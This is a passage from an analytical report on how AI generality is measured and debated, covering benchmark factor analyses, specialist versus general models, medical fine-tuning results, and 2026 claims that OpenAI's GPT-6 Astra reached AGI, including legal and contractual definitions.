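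Claudiness was barely larger than a component that random data would produce. But it matched Anthropic's known emphasis on coding, so Epoch AI counts it as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Claude later succeeded in mathematics, which shows that such a weakness need not last, but the improvement could have come from general progress or from extra work on mathematics.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapted three classic psychological tests for ten models. In a search game that tests spatial memory, people averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the easy version with images and 0.88 on the hard one, while the models' scores ranged from 0 to 1. When a text description was added to the image, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. Scores on another test, which involves completing visual patterns, had a correlation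 of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the result suggests that the usual benchmarks miss some abilities.

Unevenness matters most when people choose among leading models, because those models differ little in general ability. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.79 across all models, so that 79 per cent of the variance on each test is common to both and 21 per cent is specific to that test. If the standard deviation of general ability among leading models is a quarter of that among all models, the common variance falls to a sixteenth, from 79 to about 5, while the specific variance stays at 21. The correlation among leading models is then 5/26, or about 0.19.

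The same effect complicates Krakauer's claim that the general factor has weakened since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the largest component's share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released since September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional. Zhu found a single dominant factor in a larger set of newer scores, though those scores covered a wider range of models.

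Krakauer also points to the correlations between five benchmarks after the general factor is removed. Seven of the ten become negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24, which he sees as a sign of specialisation. However, the calculation itself nearly guarantees a negative average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five results. After that subtraction, each model's five remainders add up to zero, so a high value on one benchmark has to be offset by lower values on others. If the remainders have the same variance on every benchmark, their average correlation is exactly −1/4.

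Advanced mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. This suggests narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, though the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### Chess, proteins and mathematics

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses AlphaFold as its main example of a system that succeeded by specialising in one problem. But some of the best-known AI results in mathematics came from general-purpose models. The table lists each system's range separately from any specialised training or help it received.

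| Achievement | System | Range | Specialised training or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess far above human level | Stockfish | Chess | Methods for searching and judging chess positions |
| Accurate prediction of protein structures | AlphaFold | Protein structures | Design and training specific to proteins |
| Silver-medal standard, 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Mathematics | Training on formal problems, and software that checks proofs |
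| Gold-medal standard, 2025 olympiad | Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | General | Extra training in mathematical reasoning for Google DeepMind's model |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Claude | General | A mathematician's guidance, and software that checks proofs |

Chess suits a specialist because the rules are exact, the result is clear and a program can examine millions of positions a second. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more generally that planning can require an impossible amount of computation in the worst case, so a system that deals with only one kind of environment can save computation by exploiting that environment's structure. Stockfish and AlphaFold show that a specialist can be excellent, but they don't show that a generalist must be worse, because neither provides a controlled comparison with a general system that had the same data, computing power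 and engineering effort.

In mathematics, general models soon overtook a specialised system. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method behind its game-playing program AlphaZero. People translated the 2024 olympiad problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof and a companion geometry system solved four of the six problems, taking up to three days on some. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

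The problems were different and the newer systems benefited from an extra year of progress, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being general. It does show that a system can reach gold-medal standard in mathematics without being limited to mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a much harder case. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

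This is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can contribute to the hardest work in a specialised field. But Claude had an expert's guidance and a specialised tool, so this result doesn't show that specialisation is useless. A general model could likewise use Stockfish to choose its chess moves, and would then play as well as Stockfish. It makes less sense to ask whether a general system beats a specialist when the two work together.

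### General and medical language models

Medicine allows closer comparisons because developers often train a general language model further on medical material, so researchers can test the model before and after. *Medmarks* (2026) compared six medical models with their general counterparts and found that the medical versions did better on most of its datasets. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two medical models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B, scored about 17 and 20 per cent higher than the general models they came from.

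The benefit of specialised training isn't always so large. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), further training on German medical text improved a 24-billion-parameter model by only 1.57 per cent on average, less than it improved smaller models. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested whether models could critically assess biomedical articles. Some medical and general models scored similarly, general models led in several cases, and only one pair differed significantly.

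Medical training can make a model worse at medical language. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a general version of Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medicine. UltraMedical did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more often overconfident about specialised terms. The researchers found that the extra training had overemphasised the parts of the model that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising the model's knowledge.

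Comparing a medical model with the best general model of a similar size gives a different result from comparing it with the model it was trained from. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Qwen3-8B, a general model with no extra medical training, had the highest average score. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) tested whether models invent details about medical images, and general models beat medical ones of the same size on all five types of image. However, one of its two comparisons was between Qwen3-VL and MedGemma, which come from different model families, so the difference may reflect the quality of the original models more than the effect of medical training.

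These results are consistent if medical training usually helps but general models are improving quickly. Suppose a general model scores 50 on a medical test and further medical training raises its score by a fifth, to 60. If a newer general model scores 62, it beats the medical model even though the training helped. Giving the newer model the same training might put a specialist ahead again, and *Medmarks* predicts that adapting the best general models would improve them further.

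The comparisons test only one kind of specialist, a general model with extra training. None includes a system trained only on medicine, so they can't show whether building a specialist from scratch, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, is better. They do suggest that a good general model is a valuable starting point for a specialist.

### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when learning one task makes a system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues expect it when tasks compete for a model's limited capacity, or when training on one task changes the model's parameters in a way that harms another. Tasks with a similar structure, they say, can instead help each other. They predict that a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry would fall behind a protein specialist, but they base this on the argument about negative transfer and give no measurements of such a system.

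Studies of language models offer some indirect evidence. Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) but lower on the factor for predicting the next word (correlation −0.50). Hardy and colleagues found that as scaling improves performance on one benchmark, performance on another can get worse. These findings are compatible with negative transfer, but the models also differed in other ways, such as their training data.

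Positive correlations between benchmarks don't rule out negative transfer. A developer might double a model's size and train it more heavily on coding. If the larger size adds ten points to both coding and translation, and the extra coding training adds five to coding but takes two from translation, both scores still rise, so the final scores alone don't reveal the harm to translation.

An experiment could directly measure interference between tasks by training one model on coding, another on translation and a third on both. If all three had the same total amount of training, the third would get less training on each task, so a lower score might reflect that instead of interference. The researchers would therefore need a fourth model trained on both tasks, with as much training on each as the specialised models had. They would also have to repeat the experiment with larger models, which may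 have enough capacity for both tasks even if a small model does not.

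## What the definitions say about the systems of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither man said which definition he was using.

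Brockman seems to doubt that AGI has a precise definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing, where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch, he expected that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That forecast is about people's opinions, so it could come true even if their thresholds were quite different.

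Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI's official account didn't use the term. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang had also said AGI "has already been achieved" in March, more than five months before Astra came out. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

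### How the meaning of "AGI" has shifted

In the September 2026 Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser describes how generality has become confused with superhuman ability. The researchers who first adopted the term expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. He treats level of ability and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

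Agüera y Arcas therefore dates AGI to those early models. He argues that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because a system must learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word well, and people can then ask it for almost anything. Musser notes that humans are different, since people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

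Other veterans of the field disagree. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from much less reading. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. This is a stronger objection to calling Astra a superintelligence than to calling it AGI, since a human-level system need not do anything a skilled person can't. Bach's objection is about efficiency, which Agüera y Arcas's criterion ignores, so the three could reach different verdicts on Astra even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

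### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the position that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The results it collects fall into three groups.

Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the adapter that preserves its reasoning.

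Astra's other scores left more room for improvement: 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3 on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4 on AutomationBench. These scores alone don't show whether Astra falls short of people. A score of 41 per cent would be superhuman if experts got 20 and poor if they got 90, so applying a definition with a human standard also requires the human score.

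The third group consists of tests that nobody had run on Astra directly. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain by its design. Some older proposals on the society's list are harder to carry out. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, so Astra would need a robot body. The robot student test requires a machine to complete a university degree, which Astra had not had time to do because it was one week old.

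The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The work is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but only the formalisation and verification count towards Astra's breadth.

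This objection is sound for a claim about a named model. Suppose one system passes tests 1 to 5 of a set of ten and another passes tests 6 to 10. Their developer can advertise success on all ten, but a customer who has one of the systems gets only half of that range. A single product that sent each request to the right system would be one agent with the full range, much like Drexler's collection of services. But it would have to choose the right system itself, and separate results for each system don't test that.

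### Ten tasks and a bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet on one of the tests on the society's list. The bet is between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if AI's chance of success is above about 91 per cent.

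The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three others are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Marcus referred to these criteria in his response to Huang. The society reports that he and Brundage regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

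Success would be strong evidence because the tasks are so different. Failure would be much weaker evidence because nearly every human would also fail. Someone who can't produce any of the three prize-winning works can complete at most seven tasks. The list draws partly on criteria that Marcus had proposed for matching leading humans, so it tests level of ability as well as breadth.

Astra has relevant results for a few of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests the learning of new games, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones, and the Navier–Stokes work involved formalising a proof. But formalising one proof doesn't show an ability to formalise arbitrary proofs, and the judges haven't ruled on any task. The bet also refers to "AI systems", in the plural, so eight specialised systems that each perform one task could arguably win it for Brundage. Their success would not be evidence that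 any of them is generally intelligent.

### What each definition would need to know

The table applies the main definitions to Astra.

| Definition | Relevant evidence | What a verdict would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Success in unfamiliar games | Scores on a sample of environments weighted by simplicity, and a threshold, because the formula gives only a number |
| Goertzel | Results on many kinds of task | A list of contexts with weights, and the resources Astra used in each |
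| Chollet | Fewer actions than people on most game levels | A measure of what Astra knew beforehand, and a link between the games and other tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High scores in mathematics | Scores in all ten domains, especially long-term memory storage |
| Burnell and colleagues | Action counts for people on the same games | Results for Astra and a sample of adults on the same unpublished tasks, for ten faculties |
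| OpenAI's charter | Demonstrations of office and design work | The share of valuable work at which Astra outperforms people |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Fast learning in games | A definition of utility, and learning speeds on other tasks, including physical ones |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superhuman results in some fields | Comparisons with people in virtually all domains of interest |

Some of the missing items could be measured, while others are choices that no experiment can settle. Memory involves both, because better tests could show how well Astra's notes work but not whether they should count as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system remembers by changing its internal parameters or by writing notes, provided it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept such workarounds.

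Brockman's interview also gives a little evidence on Chollet's question about how much skill comes from the developers. OpenAI's staff had spent the year writing instructions to show its models the right way to do things. Brockman said a number of these instructions made Astra perform worse, because it found better approaches without them. This suggests that Astra depends less on such instructions. But it is an anecdote from the company's president, and it concerns only the instructions, not the much larger store of knowledge that Astra acquired in training.

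A single gap is enough to fail a definition that requires competence at everything. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales relies on this in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), where he is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such finding would refute the claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability. It would make little difference under OpenAI's charter, which allows for gaps.

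OpenAI's charter is the obvious standard for its own model, but the company published little evidence on whether the model meets it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. Brockman's claim therefore lacks its most direct evidence, though the omission doesn't show how Astra would have scored.

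Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, makes a deeper objection to the charter. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. An AI system could therefore stop meeting the definition by lowering the price of the work it does well. Suppose it outperforms people at work worth $60 billion out of a total of $100 billion. If competition from the system then halves the price of that work, the work is worth $30 billion out of $70 billion, or 43 per cent, which is no longer "most". OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools.

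At least one organisation did apply a definition it had fixed in advance. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets the definition the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. It calls this "competent AGI", the first of four stages, and says that Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable qualifies when it runs inside the right software. Fixing the definition beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the result, but doesn't make it a good definition. Forrester's "competent" also doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as "competent" in Google DeepMind's grid.

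### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally defines breadth without using the term AGI. Under the Act, a "general-purpose AI model" must display "significant generality", be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and be something developers can build into a variety of other systems. Providers of such models have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The definition doesn't mention human performance, so a model could qualify while being worse than people at every task it performs.

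"Significant generality" is too vague for a company to tell whether its model qualifies, so the European Commission proposed a rough rule in guidelines from July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. At a plausible rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, 100,000 chips would reach that number in about 17 minutes, so Astra is clearly above the threshold.

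Computation is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how many things a model can do. The Commission therefore allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess isn't general-purpose even if its training used ten times the threshold, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is general. In doubtful cases, someone still has to judge what counts as a wide range of tasks, and the guidelines give examples rather than a formula.

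The Act attaches further duties to the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one. If a company calls its model AGI, that has no legal effect. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Brockman's announcement did not trigger a review in Europe, which does not check models before their release.

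### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The charter's definition of AGI was too loose to decide when the rights ended. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies had agreed to use a financial test instead, based on the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. That test was easier to verify, but it no longer required breadth.

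In October 2025 the companies revised the arrangement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The verdict would have fewer consequences than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products, including those developed after AGI, until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged.

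Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. It gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and continues OpenAI's payments to Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Under the earlier agreement, a formal declaration that Astra was AGI would have gone to the expert panel for a decision. Brockman could therefore welcome journalists to the AGI era in September without any contractual consequence.

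Agreements between companies may again include a measure of intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. To set such a limit, the laboratories would need a scale and would have to decide how it combines different abilities. Suppose people score 100 in each of ten fields and the agreed limit is an average of 150. A system that scores 100 in nine fields and 550 in AI research would be within the limit, with an average of 145, even though it might be able to design a successor that exceeds it.
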